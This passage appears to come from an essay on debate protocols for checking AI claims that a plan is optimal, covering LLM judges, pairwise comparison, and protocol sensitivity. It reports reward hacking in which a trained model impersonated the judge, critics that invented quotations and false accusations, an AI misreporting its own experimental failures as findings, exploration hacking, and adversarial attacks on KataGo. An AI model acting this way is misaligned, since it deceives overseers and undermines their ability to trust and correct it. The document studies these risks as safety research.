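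Many of the refutations needed no new idea. METR classified the records up to March 2026, which together had made training 31 times faster. Techniques that contributors took directly from papers or software libraries made it 6.7 times faster, adaptations of existing work 3.0 times, and inventions 1.6 times (the factors multiply). A challenger who had read the literature could have refuted many of the early claims. One AI agent improved the existing recipe after discovering that the compiled program had been ignoring one of its settings, a bug people had missed for months.

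Later records could take many experiments to find. The change to the attention layers that saved 0.6 seconds in May 2026 came from three students who had tried a couple of dozen lines of work, most of which made things worse. About a third of their ideas failed after a single run, and they tested most of the others with eight runs. On another track of the speedrun, which counts training steps instead of seconds, Prime Intellect, an AI company, let AI agents search largely on their own. The agents used about 10,000 runs and 14,000 GPU hours to reduce the count from 2,990 steps to 2,930. They were good at tuning settings and combining methods but had difficulty producing new ones.

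Checking was easy by comparison. The students timed ten runs of their version and ten of the old one, about 13 minutes of training for each version. They needed that many runs because the gain was small. A lead of several seconds would show up in two or three.

djdumpling, one of the students, described the old recipe as "a tight local optimum along nearly every direction we probed". The post adds that this held only for directions the recipe had already explored. Replacing a part means beating something that experts have tuned for months, whereas a new part only has to be better than nothing. The students' own improvement was an addition of this kind.

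Five months later, the record had fallen from 81.2 seconds to 6.7. The last step, from 39.9 seconds, also came largely from adding something. Brunborg noticed that the machine's ordinary processors were mostly idle during training. Some Parameter Golf entrants had built n-gram tables, and Brunborg used the idle processors to build one from 37 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The model receives the most common next tokens as hints and learns how much weight to give them. This cut the time by 83.2%, more than the 81.4% that all the earlier records since January 2025 had achieved together.

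So the students were right that small changes to the existing parts rarely helped, and a recipe twelve times faster was still possible.

### The claims that leave no story

These cases can't show how often a widely believed optimality claim is false. People write about a claim when somebody refutes it, so a collection of refutations leaves out true claims and false ones that nobody has refuted yet. When Bloom included the unit distance problem in a list of ten leading Erdős problems on April 16, 2026, the conjecture was false but looked like any other claim that had survived decades of attention.

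The failed searches are mostly missing too. METR warns that the speedrun's history contains only the ideas that worked, and Wood warns that you can't tell from one correct AI proof how many wrong ones came before it. The 67 AlphaEvolve problems are better evidence because the list includes the failures. But Georgiev and colleagues mainly chose problems where the goal is to construct something that scores well, which suits AlphaEvolve.

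There is probably also a bias towards claims whose refutations are easy to check. Anyone can count products or time a training run. If someone had a better economic policy or a better plan for a hospital, other people might never agree that it was better, so the old claim would survive.

In 1970, the best known method for multiplying two 2×2 matrices used seven multiplications. For 4×4 matrices the best used 49, among methods that also work when the entries are blocks of complex numbers. Winograd proved in 1971 that seven is the minimum for the 2×2 case, but no 4×4 method of this kind with fewer than 49 appeared until 2025.

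## Comparing two options instead of rating one

In 1970, someone choosing a method for multiplying 4×4 matrices only needed to know that 49 products is fewer than the ordinary method's 64, not whether 49 was the minimum. A claim like this, that one named option is better than another, is a comparative claim. It was easy to check in 1970, and it was still true after AlphaEvolve found a method with 48.

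Developers can build a debate around comparative claims instead of optimality claims:

1. Each debater privately chooses an option from the agreed set, and both reveal their choices at the same time.
2. Each debater argues for its own option and attacks the other's.
3. The judge picks the better option, and the debater who proposed it wins.

Suppose the town with 4 million to spend uses this procedure. One debater proposes the bridge, worth 5 points, and the other proposes the clinic and the library, worth 6 points together. The judge should pick the clinic and the library, and nobody has to show that this plan is the best available.

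The attacks matter because an option can look better than it is. A debater might have left out the cost of the clinic's staff, or proposed a plan that breaks one of the rules. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, analyse a conference organiser who checks an AI system's schedule against a list of requirements. If the schedule breaks one of 20 requirements, a single random check finds the problem one time in 20. An opponent who has found the problem can name the requirement, so the organiser only has to check that one. The analysis covers only statements that are definitely true or false. Many steps in a comparison involve such statements, such as whether a plan fits the budget, but the final verdict that one plan is better often isn't definitely true or false.

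### The best the debaters could find

In the two-round argument about vacations, Bob hears Alice's destination before he names his own, so he could copy her plan, find the same hotel for a dollar less, and win. A debater who can win like that has little reason to look for a much better plan. When both debaters commit at the same time, neither knows how good the other's option will be, so each has a reason to improve its own as far as it can. But then nobody makes the easy improvements to the winning plan. Developers can find these by running another debate with the winner as one of the two options.

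If the judge ranks the pair correctly, the procedure selects the better of the two options the debaters found. Suppose each debater examines 50 options at random from a list of a million and proposes the best one. The chance that the winner is among the top 1% of the list is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, compared with 39% for one debater working alone. The chance that it is the best on the list is one in 10,000. The procedure is therefore a decent way to get a good option but provides almost no evidence that the option is the best.

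Comparing two options also limits the damage to the judge's conclusion when a debater overlooks a better option. In a debate over whether a plan is the best available, a challenger who misses the better option loses, and the judge may wrongly accept that the plan is the best. If the debaters are comparing two named options instead, the one who misses a better option proposes a worse one, but the judge can still correctly decide which of the two is better.

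Debaters trained to win will propose whatever is most likely to win, which may not be the best option they know. Suppose a debater knows a plan worth 90 whose advantages are hard to explain, and another worth 80 whose advantages are obvious. If the judge would choose the second plan seven times out of ten, training will teach the debater to propose it. The opponent has the same incentive, so the judge may never see the plan worth 90. The judge's mistakes then affect which plans the debaters propose, as well as which plan wins.

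### More than two options

A judge can find the best of n listed options with n − 1 comparisons by keeping the winner each time and comparing it with the next option. No method can guarantee finding the best option with fewer comparisons, because every other option has to lose at least once.

With an unreliable judge, the order of comparisons matters. Suppose there are eight plans and the judge picks the better of two plans 90% of the time. One method goes down the list, comparing the current winner with the next plan. If the best plan is first on the list, it has to win seven comparisons, which happens 48% of the time. In a knockout tournament, it needs only three wins, which happens 73% of the time. Both methods take seven comparisons in total.

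Real judges make more mistakes when two options are close. In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry described a simple model of this. Each option has a positive number s, its strength, and the probability that option A wins against option B is:

P(A beats B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

If three plans have strengths of 3, 2 and 1, the first beats the second 60% of the time, the second beats the third 67% of the time, and the first beats the third 75% of the time. Multiplying the odds of the first two matchups, 3 to 2 and 2 to 1, gives the odds of the last, 3 to 1. After many comparisons of the first plan with the second and of the second with the third, someone can therefore predict how often the first would beat the third.

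If a judge picks the better plan 60% of the time, taking the majority of five verdicts raises that to 68%, provided the errors are independent. Asking again doesn't help if the judge misunderstands the plans in the same way every time.

### How well model judges compare pairs

Developers often use language models as judges, so there is a lot of evidence on how these models compare options. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested whether GPT-5 could pick the best of four chatbot answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. GPT-5 rated each answer separately from 0 to 100, and the highest-rated answer counted as its pick.

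The ratings correlated fairly well with the reference scores (0.47), but picking the highest-rated answer achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have. Much of the correlation came from prompts whose answers were all good or all bad. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was 0.27. GPT-5 also used only about 20 different ratings, so two-thirds of the pairs tied.

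Landesberg then had GPT-5 compare the answers directly on 7,000 pairs. It could call a tie.

| | Separate ratings | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs tied | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Share of possible improvement achieved | 21.1% | 61.2% |

About 500 of the pairs contained a deliberately unhelpful answer, which raised both methods' figures in the second row. The ratings tied on 3,662 pairs whose reference scores differed. Direct comparison was right on 78.5% of these, ranging from 66.3% when the difference was small to 94.1% when it was large. So GPT-5 could often tell which answer was better even when it had rated the two equally when scoring them separately. In stricter tests with four answers, direct comparison did not always help.

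Most of these prompts had no single right answer, so the result applies fairly directly to questions about which option is best. But anyone can read a chatbot's answer in a minute or two, and nobody had trained the models to win these comparisons.

A direct comparison can also produce a winner when the options hardly differ. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) compared forced choices with separate ratings from two small OpenAI models. The average difference between the two answers' ratings was 0.19 points out of 10 for one model and 0.36 for the other. Both models still picked winners, but on many questions where the ratings were nearly equal, the winner often changed when the model judged the same pair again. A judge should therefore be allowed to say that neither plan is clearly better.

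The order in which the judge reads the options can also affect the verdict. In a 2023 test, Lianmin Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4 pairs of similar answers in both orders, and it gave the same verdict both times in only about 65% of cases. Newer models may do better, but researchers still routinely run each comparison in both orders. If the verdict changes, it is sensible to conclude that the judge hasn't found a difference.

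According to *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026), such changes are concentrated in close pairs, where people also disagree with one another. If the options really are close, it hardly matters which one wins. But two plans can also seem close because the judge doesn't understand the one large difference between them. For example, a judge who doesn't know that a drug in one hospital plan interacts badly with a common medicine may waver between that plan and a safe one. Debate can help in this case because the opponent can explain the interaction.

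*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) summarises earlier findings that comparing options side by side makes both people and models more sensitive to superficial traits such as length and tone, although separate ratings are easier to manipulate with answers designed to fool the judge. Some debate training results from 2026 suggest that comparison can lose its greater resistance to such answers when a model trains against the judge.

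### Preferences that run in circles

The n − 1 method assumes that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Judges don't always follow this rule. Suppose a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If the judge compares two of them and then compares the winner with the third, the option that enters last always wins, so whoever sets the order determines the result.

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found such circles in language models' judgments of chatbot answers. As a result, when every chatbot was compared with one fixed rival, their ranking depended on which rival the researchers chose. A bias towards one position in the pair was a major cause, and running every comparison in both orders helped for stronger judges. Rewording the instructions helped less, and *ELSPR* (2025) notes that an earlier attempt with six different prompts brought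 only limited improvement. *Pair Difficulty Matters* cites a 2026 study in which more capable judges were not steadily more consistent, and 85–90% of the violations involved ties.

The 2025 study of circles recommends comparing every option with every other and fitting the Bradley–Terry model to the results. For eight options, this takes 28 comparisons instead of seven. The study also describes a tournament that needs fewer comparisons because it chooses the pairings as it goes, and it gives nearly the same ranking.

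The fitted model always produces a ranking, even when the preferences are circular. If A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time, and C beats A 70% of the time, the best fit gives all three the same strength. It then wrongly predicts 50% for every pair. The original table of results is worth checking before relying on the strengths.

These circles come from the judge's mistakes or inconsistency, but others exist even when every comparison is correct. KataGo is a program that plays Go better than any human. In 2022 and 2023, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary, a second program, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. Yet weak human players beat the adversary, and KataGo would easily beat those players.

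The adversary wins by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then surrounding the ring. KataGo evaluates the ring as safe until it can no longer be saved, whereas a human player usually sees the danger.

Defences have only partly worked. In 2024, Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three: training KataGo on hand-built examples of the attack, training it against a series of new adversaries, and replacing its neural network with one of a different design. Some stopped known attacks, but none withstood a newly trained adversary. Most of the new adversaries used variations on the ring. A defence's success against known attacks was therefore poor evidence that it would stop new ones.

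These games were all scored correctly, but "wins against" doesn't put Go players in order, so "which player is the best?" has no answer until someone picks a different measure. KataGo does extremely well by its average result against professionals, but badly by its result against its most dangerous opponent. Plans for computer security, pricing or military defence have the same problem, because their value depends on how someone else responds.

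A bridge's value to the town doesn't depend on which project the judge compares it with, so correct comparisons between such projects can't form a cycle. A judge can still create one by choosing whichever plan wins on more criteria. Suppose plan A ranks first on cost, second on speed and third on safety, plan B ranks third, first and second, and plan C ranks second, third and first. A beats C on cost and speed, C beats B on cost and safety, and B beats A on speed and safety. Fixing the weights of the criteria in advance prevents such cycles.

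### The best of a bad lot

In *Laws and Symmetry* (1989), the philosopher Bas van Fraassen criticised the idea that scientists should believe the best available explanation of the evidence. Scientists can choose only among explanations that somebody has thought of, and these may all be false, so the one they choose may be just "the best of a bad lot". A debate over two plans has the same weakness, since a judge who always picks the better plan will still pick a terrible one if both are terrible.

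A judge could correctly choose the better of two pieces of work when neither is good enough to use, and this is a realistic worry with AI systems. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six leading models work that staff at Epoch AI, a research organisation, do regularly, such as designing charts and planning research. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average, and the work on every task would have needed revision or rejection if a member of staff had submitted it. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs gave no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models.

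In one of several replies to van Fraassen, Peter Lipton argued in 1993 that nobody can be good at ranking theories and hopeless at thinking of true ones. Scientists rank theories using background theories, which earlier scientists chose the same way. If the rankings are reliable, the background theories must be mostly true, so people must have thought of true theories before.

This reply is somewhat convincing for plans. A town engineer who can reliably tell which of two bridge designs is safer probably knows enough to propose a decent bridge. The reply is less convincing when people can compare options without knowing how to produce a good one. Anyone can add up the lengths of two tours through 85,900 cities and say which is shorter, without knowing how to find a short one.

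Lipton also pointed out that a theory and its denial can't both be false, so a scientist who could reliably compare them would know which to believe. The equivalent pair for a plan is "the bridge" and "something better than the bridge". Comparing those two would settle the optimality claim, but the judge can't do it because the second is not a plan that anyone can examine or carry out.

The more practical reply is to compare the winner with another option the town has, such as doing nothing. If the judge prefers no project to the winning plan, the town knows that both debaters' plans were bad. This comparison takes little effort and doesn't require anyone to invent a new option.

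When debate is used for training, the debater who proposes the less bad plan gets a reward. According to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, researchers have done little work on how a judge should pick between two wrong answers so that the model still improves. Rewarding the less bad plan should lead to better plans over time if the judge can see which one is closer to a good plan, but if the judge picks the one with the better prose, the debaters will learn to improve their writing instead.

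### When both debaters miss the same option

Irving and colleagues suggest using the same model for both debaters, but two copies are likely to share blind spots. Suppose each copy has a 30% chance of finding the best plan. If the searches are independent, the chance that at least one copy finds it is 51%. If the copies always find the same plans, the chance stays at 30%.

Copies of a model that search in similar ways may also propose the same plan. The judge then has nothing to compare and could easily mistake the agreement for evidence that the plan is the best. Developers can require the second debater to propose something substantially different, use a model from another company, or ask a person to supply one of the options.

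A person may well have a better option than the debaters. In a later round of Epoch AI's tests, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard expected of employees. But model judges tend to favour answers they wrote themselves, according to earlier research that Zhang and colleagues cite, so a judge built on the same model as the debaters could reject the one option they had missed. Hiding who wrote each option may not be enough, since a model could favour its own style without knowing whose it was. It is safer to have a person make the comparison, or at least a model unrelated to the debaters, and to test the judge first on pairs in which the human option is known to be better.

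### Debates in front of weaker judges

Three experiments from 2026 tested whether arguments help a judge weaker than the debaters. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used programming contest problems and visual logic puzzles. A strong model proposed a solution, a copy of that model, acting as critic, agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. For comparison, the judge also heard the proposer argue alone.

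The critic raised macro-F1, which gives equal weight to identifying correct solutions and identifying wrong ones, by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models. In the other two, the score hardly moved. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones. In all five pairings the model was better at checking solutions than at producing them, so that advantage alone didn't predict where debate would work.

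The judge also had to check what the critic said. In the three successful pairings, judges who reached a correct verdict had usually checked for themselves. In one of the unsuccessful pairings, the share who did so fell from 67–82% without a critic to 16–31% with one. Those judges tended to summarise the disagreement instead of testing the critic's claims. The critic's opening statement accounted for the whole improvement, and further rounds of argument made almost no difference.

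This experiment used tests or a hidden answer to grade each solution as right or wrong. The critic had to find a fault in a visible solution, and nobody asked whether another correct program was faster or simpler. The results therefore support the fault-finding half of the comparative procedure but provide little evidence about whether the judge can compare two working plans. Elasky and colleagues suggest a test that developers could adapt. Before using debate, developers can check on known cases whether the debaters rank pairs better than the judge does and whether the judge verifies their arguments.

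*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared human judges with model judges. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated unfamiliar scientific and technological topics, such as supersonic aircraft. One defended a true statement and the other a false one. Judges chose between the statements before and after reading the debate.

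People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after the debate. It started below 50% partly because the experiment deliberately included many people with a mistaken belief about the general topic. When a single model argued for one statement and answered the judge's questions, accuracy did not improve (51.3% before and 48.8% after). Groups of people who had read the debate were more accurate when they voted than individuals were, and a vote weighted by confidence reached 65.3%.

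Model judges gave mixed results. Without any instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. When Carro and colleagues had panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discuss the debate until they agreed, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. In panels of identical models, judges often switched from a correct minority answer to the majority's.

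These judges chose between two options, as in the comparative procedure, but one option was always true, and a judge choosing between two plans has no such guarantee. The human result is also modest. A judge who ranked each pair correctly 57.6% of the time would pick the best of eight plans in a knockout tournament about 19% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance. The weighted vote would raise the 19% to 28%, and people might do better on a familiar subject.

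The third experiment trained the debaters. Training a model on rewards from an AI judge often leads to reward hacking, in which the model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task better. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on maths problems, using rewards based on a weaker, fixed model's verdicts on whether each final answer was correct.

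Without a critic, the model soon learned to fool the judge. By 60% of the way through training, almost all of its solutions included text that impersonated the judge or the critic, and its rewards kept rising as its accuracy fell. When the model also had to play a critic rewarded for convincing the judge that solutions were wrong, the judge remained about as reliable as before, and accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic. Training with the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Accuracy also stayed near its peak, which is more important for tasks without an answer key because developers who can't measure accuracy don't know when to stop training.

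Debate did not remove the incentive to exploit the judge. Without a word limit, the critic won almost every time by writing at great length. With a weakened judge, it invented quotations from the solution and made false accusations. The researchers kept the game balanced by limiting critiques to 150 words, though a short limit can prevent the critic from explaining a subtle mistake. They also found that a critic could learn to recognise correct solutions well but was slow to learn to convince the judge of the truth. A debater that knows which of two plans is better may have the same difficulty.

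In one of their side experiments, they showed the judge two of the model's solutions at once and rewarded the preferred one, with no critic. The model learned to exploit the judge faster than when the judge saw one solution at a time, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. Landesberg found that direct comparison worked better than ratings, but those answers came from models that weren't learning from the judge's choices. A judge who compares a fixed set of plans well may do much worse once debaters train to win the comparison.

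The maths problems each had one right final answer, and Kenton and colleagues leave open whether debate training works for tasks without one. There is reason to doubt that it works for "best option" questions, because a critic can refute a wrong answer to a maths problem by pointing to a faulty step, but the second-best plan for a hospital may contain none. Its only defect may be that another plan would save more patients.

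### Criticism alone or a full counter-plan

Management researchers have studied a similar choice in human groups since the 1960s. In devil's advocacy, one person or group presents a plan and another criticises it without offering an alternative. In dialectical inquiry, which Richard Mason proposed in 1969, the second group identifies the assumptions behind the plan and builds a counter-plan on the opposite assumptions. The two sides then debate, and the group settles on a final plan.

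Refuting the claim that a plan is the best available requires a counter-plan, because even the best plan may have serious faults. However, experiments don't clearly show that groups choose better when they have a counter-plan as well as criticism. In a 1990 meta-analysis, Charles Schwenk found that devil's advocacy, which only criticizes the plan, led to better decisions than expert advice that nobody challenged. Dialectical inquiry, which also presents a counter-plan, had no clear advantage over devil's advocacy.

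In a 1986 experiment by David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan, groups worked on a business case with no single right answer. Groups that used dialectical inquiry or devil's advocacy made better recommendations than groups that used ordinary discussion to reach consensus. Dialectical inquiry brought out sounder assumptions than devil's advocacy but did not produce better recommendations. Members of the consensus groups were the most satisfied and the most willing to accept their group's decision.

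This may be because these groups could use the criticism to revise the plan, so they didn't need a rival plan to benefit from it. A counter-plan built by reversing assumptions may also be poor, in which case the group spends its time rejecting it. A judge who has to pick one of two fixed options can't use criticism to improve either one. Developers could let the winning debater revise its plan after the debate, then compare the revision with the original to confirm that it is better.

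It may also matter whether the critic believes the criticism. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues reported in 2001 that people came up with more and better solutions when someone in the group really disagreed than when someone played devil's advocate. It is uncertain whether this applies to AI debaters, but it is a reason to let the second debater choose which option to defend instead of assigning it one.

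## Deciding what to conclude when no better alternative is found

If the challenger searches for a month and finds no rival option, the judge has nothing to compare with the claimant's plan. The failed search is still evidence that the claimant is right, but it may be strong evidence or almost none, depending mostly on how likely the search was to find a better option if one existed.

### The arithmetic of a failed search

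Suppose the judge initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a better option exists, and a 60% chance that the challenger's search would find one if one exists. Out of 1,000 claims like this one, 500 would be false. The search would refute 300 of those and miss 200. That leaves 700 unrefuted claims, of which 200 are false, so if the search finds nothing, the chance that a better option exists drops to 200/700, or about 29%.

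If the search finds a better alternative only 5% of the time when one exists, it refutes 25 of the 500 false claims. Of the 975 unrefuted claims, 475 are false, which is about 49%. Before the search, 50% were false, so the judge has learned almost nothing, however long the search took.

In general, if p is the probability that a better option exists and d is the detection rate (the chance that the search would find a better option if there is one), then after a failed search:

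new probability = p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

If a second, independent search with the same 60% detection rate also finds nothing, the probability that a better option exists falls from 29% to about 14%. A challenger who repeats the same steps will miss the same options, so the probability stays at 29%.

The starting probability matters as much as the search. A judge who starts out 90% sure that a better alternative exists should still be 78% sure after a failed search that had a 60% chance of finding one. How similar claims have fared is a reasonable basis for the starting probability. Anyone who had watched the NanoGPT speedrun would have put the chance that a faster recipe existed well above 50%, because the record had been broken many times.

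The same numbers help decide whether to keep looking. After the 60% search fails, another independent search of the same quality has a 17% chance of finding something better (29% × 60%). If an improvement would be worth $10 million, that search is worth up to $1.7 million. After the 5% search fails, repeating it has only a 2.4% chance of success and is worth up to about $240,000. The weak search leaves more doubt, but repeating it is worth less, so the money should go towards a better search.

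### Measuring the detection rate

The effort that went into a search is a poor guide to its detection rate. Ten thousand runs sound thorough, but they may all have tried variations on one idea. A more direct way to measure the rate is to plant improvements and see whether the challenger finds them:

1. Take a design that contains a known improvement, and remove the improvement.
2. Give the weakened design to the challenger as though it were a new proposal, with the usual time and tools.
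3. Count how often the challenger comes back with something better, whether or not it is the part that was removed.

It helps to mix these tests in with real cases, so that the challenger can't tell which ones certainly have a better option. A small number of tests leaves the challenger's success rate uncertain. If the challenger succeeds in 12 tests out of 20, the best estimate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. If a judge initially thought there was a 50% chance that a better option existed, a failed search would then lower that chance to between 16% and 39%.

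Tests that use planted improvements probably overstate the detection rate. Developers can only plant improvements that somebody has already found, and those tend to be the easier ones. For example, a 2025 test of mathematicians could not have included the construction that refuted the unit distance conjecture in 2026. An AI challenger may also reproduce a published improvement from its training data.

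Another way to estimate a challenger's detection rate is to use two challengers who search in different ways. Suppose both worked on the same set of past claims, the second refuted 25 of them, and the first had refuted 15 of those 25. The first challenger's detection rate is then roughly 60%. This estimate is also too high if both tend to miss the same alternatives.

Training can lower the challenger's detection rate and make earlier measurements of it useless, because a claimant rewarded when the search finds nothing better will learn to propose options whose flaws that challenger misses. Developers would have to repeat the tests during training, preferably with improvements that a strong model chose for being hard to find.

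A challenger might also know of a better option and keep quiet about it. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) call this risk exploration hacking. A model avoids certain strategies during training, such as giving good counterarguments it wants to hide, so that training never reinforces them. One test they suggest is to hold the first debater fixed and train its opponent further. If the opponent then starts refuting optimality claims that it used to let pass, its earlier failures to refute them were weak evidence that the claims were true. Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to reliably rule out exploration hacking.

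### When an unrefuted argument counts as correct

The early debate rules were much simpler. In the 2019 experiments by Barnes and colleagues, the judge took a debater's argument to be correct if the other debater couldn't show a flaw in it. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a similar rule for systems in use after training, where people trust the model's answer unless its opponent points out a flaw.

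A judge who concludes that an option is the best whenever no better alternative is found is treating the detection rate as 100%. If the rate is 5%, a false claim of optimality goes undetected 95% of the time. A judge who was 50% confident that the option was the best therefore becomes certain of it, when the evidence supports only 51%.

Barnes and colleagues told judges that if a debate ended with no objection still in dispute, they should assume that there were no obvious objections to any other claim. But the researchers were "pretty sure" that this was not how a judge should update. What a missing objection means depends on when debaters choose to object, which depends on how they expect the judge to treat a missing objection. A debater with a 10% chance of winning gains by making any objection that would succeed more than 10% of the time. Silence from a debater who is losing badly therefore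 suggests that it couldn't think of even a far-fetched objection, but doesn't show that no good objection exists.

### The string that nobody can find

The same writeup gives an example in which the default makes the wrong debater win. The question is whether there is a string of zeros and ones with a certain property. The honest debater has a sound argument that such a string exists. The dishonest debater says there is none, divides the possibilities into cases, and denies each case. Neither of them knows the string, so the honest debater has to guess which denial is false, and the dishonest debater almost always wins.

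A cryptographic hash function might turn any string into a 256-bit result. There are twice as many 257-bit strings as possible results, so at least two of them must share a result. Cryptographers design these functions so that finding such a pair is infeasible, even though one certainly exists.

The challenger to an optimality claim can be in the same position. Suppose the plan claimed to be best is worth 5, and the challenger proves that the average value of all the available plans is 6. For some problems, this takes only a short calculation, without looking at every plan. At least one plan must then be worth 6 or more, so the claim is false. But if most plans are worth less than 5 and a few are worth a great deal, the challenger might search for years without finding a better one. A judge should accept the proof about the average as a refutation, because requiring the challenger to produce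 a better plan would let the false claim stand.

Barnes and Christiano call the dishonest debater's case an obfuscated argument. Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, and:

- a small number of false steps make the argument invalid;
- the argument is so long that checking steps at random would probably miss them;
- neither debater knows where the false steps are.

Beth Barnes played both sides of a debate about which of two pipes squirts water further. She believed that without friction both pipes must squirt equally far, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. On the dishonest side, she argued from Bernoulli's principle, which links faster flow to lower pressure, that one pipe squirts further. On the honest side, she was fairly sure that this argument was wrong but couldn't say where the mistake was.

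Obfuscated arguments are hard to ban because honest arguments can look the same. Barnes and Christiano give the example of a dishonest debater who divides up the range of possible factors of a large number and denies that any part contains one. The honest debater can prove that the number has factors but can't find them, so they can only reply that one of the denials must be false. The dishonest debater can make the same reply to the honest proof, saying that one of its steps must be false.

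In this case, the honest debater might get around the problem by convincing the judge that a mistake in the proof would be much easier to find than a factor of the number. A failed search for mistakes is then good evidence that the proof is sound, while a failed search for factors is very weak evidence that none exist. Barnes and Christiano found no general way to make this argument about detection rates for harder questions, such as the physics problems in their experiments.

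Optimality claims can be even worse than obfuscated arguments, where both debaters at least know that the conclusion is false. When a claimant says that no better design exists, quite possibly neither debater knows whether this is true, so the claim may be false even if both are honest.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if checking steps at random would be likely to expose it if it were wrong. That could be because the argument is short, or because it is robust, meaning that its conclusion would still hold unless many of its steps were false.

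### Objecting that a claim is too fragile

A newer protocol makes robustness part of the rules. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, describe a debate that works like this:

1. The claimant splits the claim into parts and says whether each part is true. The debaters have agreed in advance on how the parts combine into an answer.
2. The challenger checks how sensitive the answer is to errors in the parts. If it is more sensitive than an agreed limit, the claimant loses immediately.
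3. Otherwise the challenger picks one part at random, and the claimant has to defend it by splitting it in the same way.
4. After a fixed number of rounds, the judge checks the one small claim that remains.

Their example is a claim that holds if most of the published papers in a field are correct and support it. Suppose the claimant lists two thirds of the papers as doing so. If the claim is false, at least a sixth of all the papers, or a quarter of those on the list, must be wrongly included. Checking one paper picked at random from the list therefore has at least a 1 in 4 chance of exposing the lie, and ten such checks would expose it about 94% of the time.

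Suppose the claimant says that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim. A single mistake would reverse the majority, and checking one of the 50 at random might have only a 1 in 50 chance of finding it. The challenger can object that the claim is too sensitive to a single mistake and win immediately, even if all 50 papers are sound.

The measure of sensitivity is called fractional block sensitivity, and working it out is a linear programme. The challenger gives each part i a weight tᵢ of zero or more, and solves:

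minimise t₁ + t₂ + … + t_q, so that every set of parts whose errors would together reverse the answer has a total weight of at least 1

The minimum total weight is the sensitivity, which Li and colleagues write as ρ. If 66 papers out of 99 support the claim, it takes 17 mistakes to lose the majority, so a weight of 1/17 on each of the 66 papers is enough, for a total of 66/17, or about 4. With 50 supporting papers, one mistake loses the majority, so each needs a weight of 1 and the total is 50. If the challenger picks parts with probability proportional to their weights, the chance of picking a false part is at least 1/ρ whenever the whole claim is false.

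The challenger only needs to know how the argument fits together, not which part is false. This is a large advantage over the original debate game, where the challenger has to find the flaw. The guarantee also holds for each individual question, whatever the other debater does.

The number of debates needed grows quickly with the number of rounds. If the sensitivity is 4 in each of three rounds, a single debate has at least a 1 in 64 (4³) chance of exposing a false claim, and about 190 debates are enough to be 95% sure of doing so. Checking everything would still take far more work, since splitting into 99 parts in each of three rounds produces 970,299 small claims.

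### One false part in a thousand

Li and colleagues' definition applies directly to optimality claims, although they don't discuss such claims. Suppose a claimant says that none of q other options is better. The claimant is then making q smaller claims, each that a particular option isn't better. If any one of these is false, the whole claim is false, so each needs a weight of 1 and the sensitivity is q. If exactly one option is better, checking one of the smaller claims at random has a 1/q chance of exposing the lie.

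For a family of 1,000 architectures, that is 1 in 1,000. If the agreed limit is 4, the challenger wins by objecting, even if no better architecture exists. Raising the limit to 1,000 would let the claimant continue, but a 95% chance of exposing a lie would then take about 3,000 random checks, which is more work than going through the whole list once.

Splitting the claim more gradually doesn't help. If the claimant keeps halving a list of 1,024 options, each step has a sensitivity of only 2, but the chance of following the false part through all ten steps is still 1 in 1,024.

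Li and colleagues also proved that no other protocol can do much better if the only way to learn about the parts is to ask for human judgments one at a time. A checker who is right with probability 1 − ε, whether the claim is true or false, needs at least (1 − 2ε)ρᵈ judgments, where d is the number of rounds. With a flat list of 1,000 options, a checker who is right 95% of the time needs at least 900 judgments. This lower bound holds even if the challenger is honest and the checker sees the whole argument in advance.

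The result assumes that one judgment reveals nothing about the others, so it need not apply when a claimant or challenger can learn about some judgments from others or from prior knowledge. For example, a challenger who knows the field may suspect that only ten of the 1,000 architectures could win, and start with those. Li and colleagues leave open whether a protocol could systematically use the challenger's ability to solve the same problems as the claimant.

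A proven bound is a more reliable way out of this problem because it covers many options at once. The proof that no workshop plan earns more than 11 used two weights and a few lines of arithmetic to rule out infinitely many plans. An argument with four or five parts has a sensitivity of at most four or five, and the judge can check every part.

Longer proofs are fragile in the same way as lists. The certificate for the tour through 85,900 cities relies on 18,312 rules, and one false rule could invalidate it. But a computer can check every rule, so sampling is unnecessary. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring debaters to prove mathematical parts in a form that a computer can check, and to debate only the parts that need human judgment.

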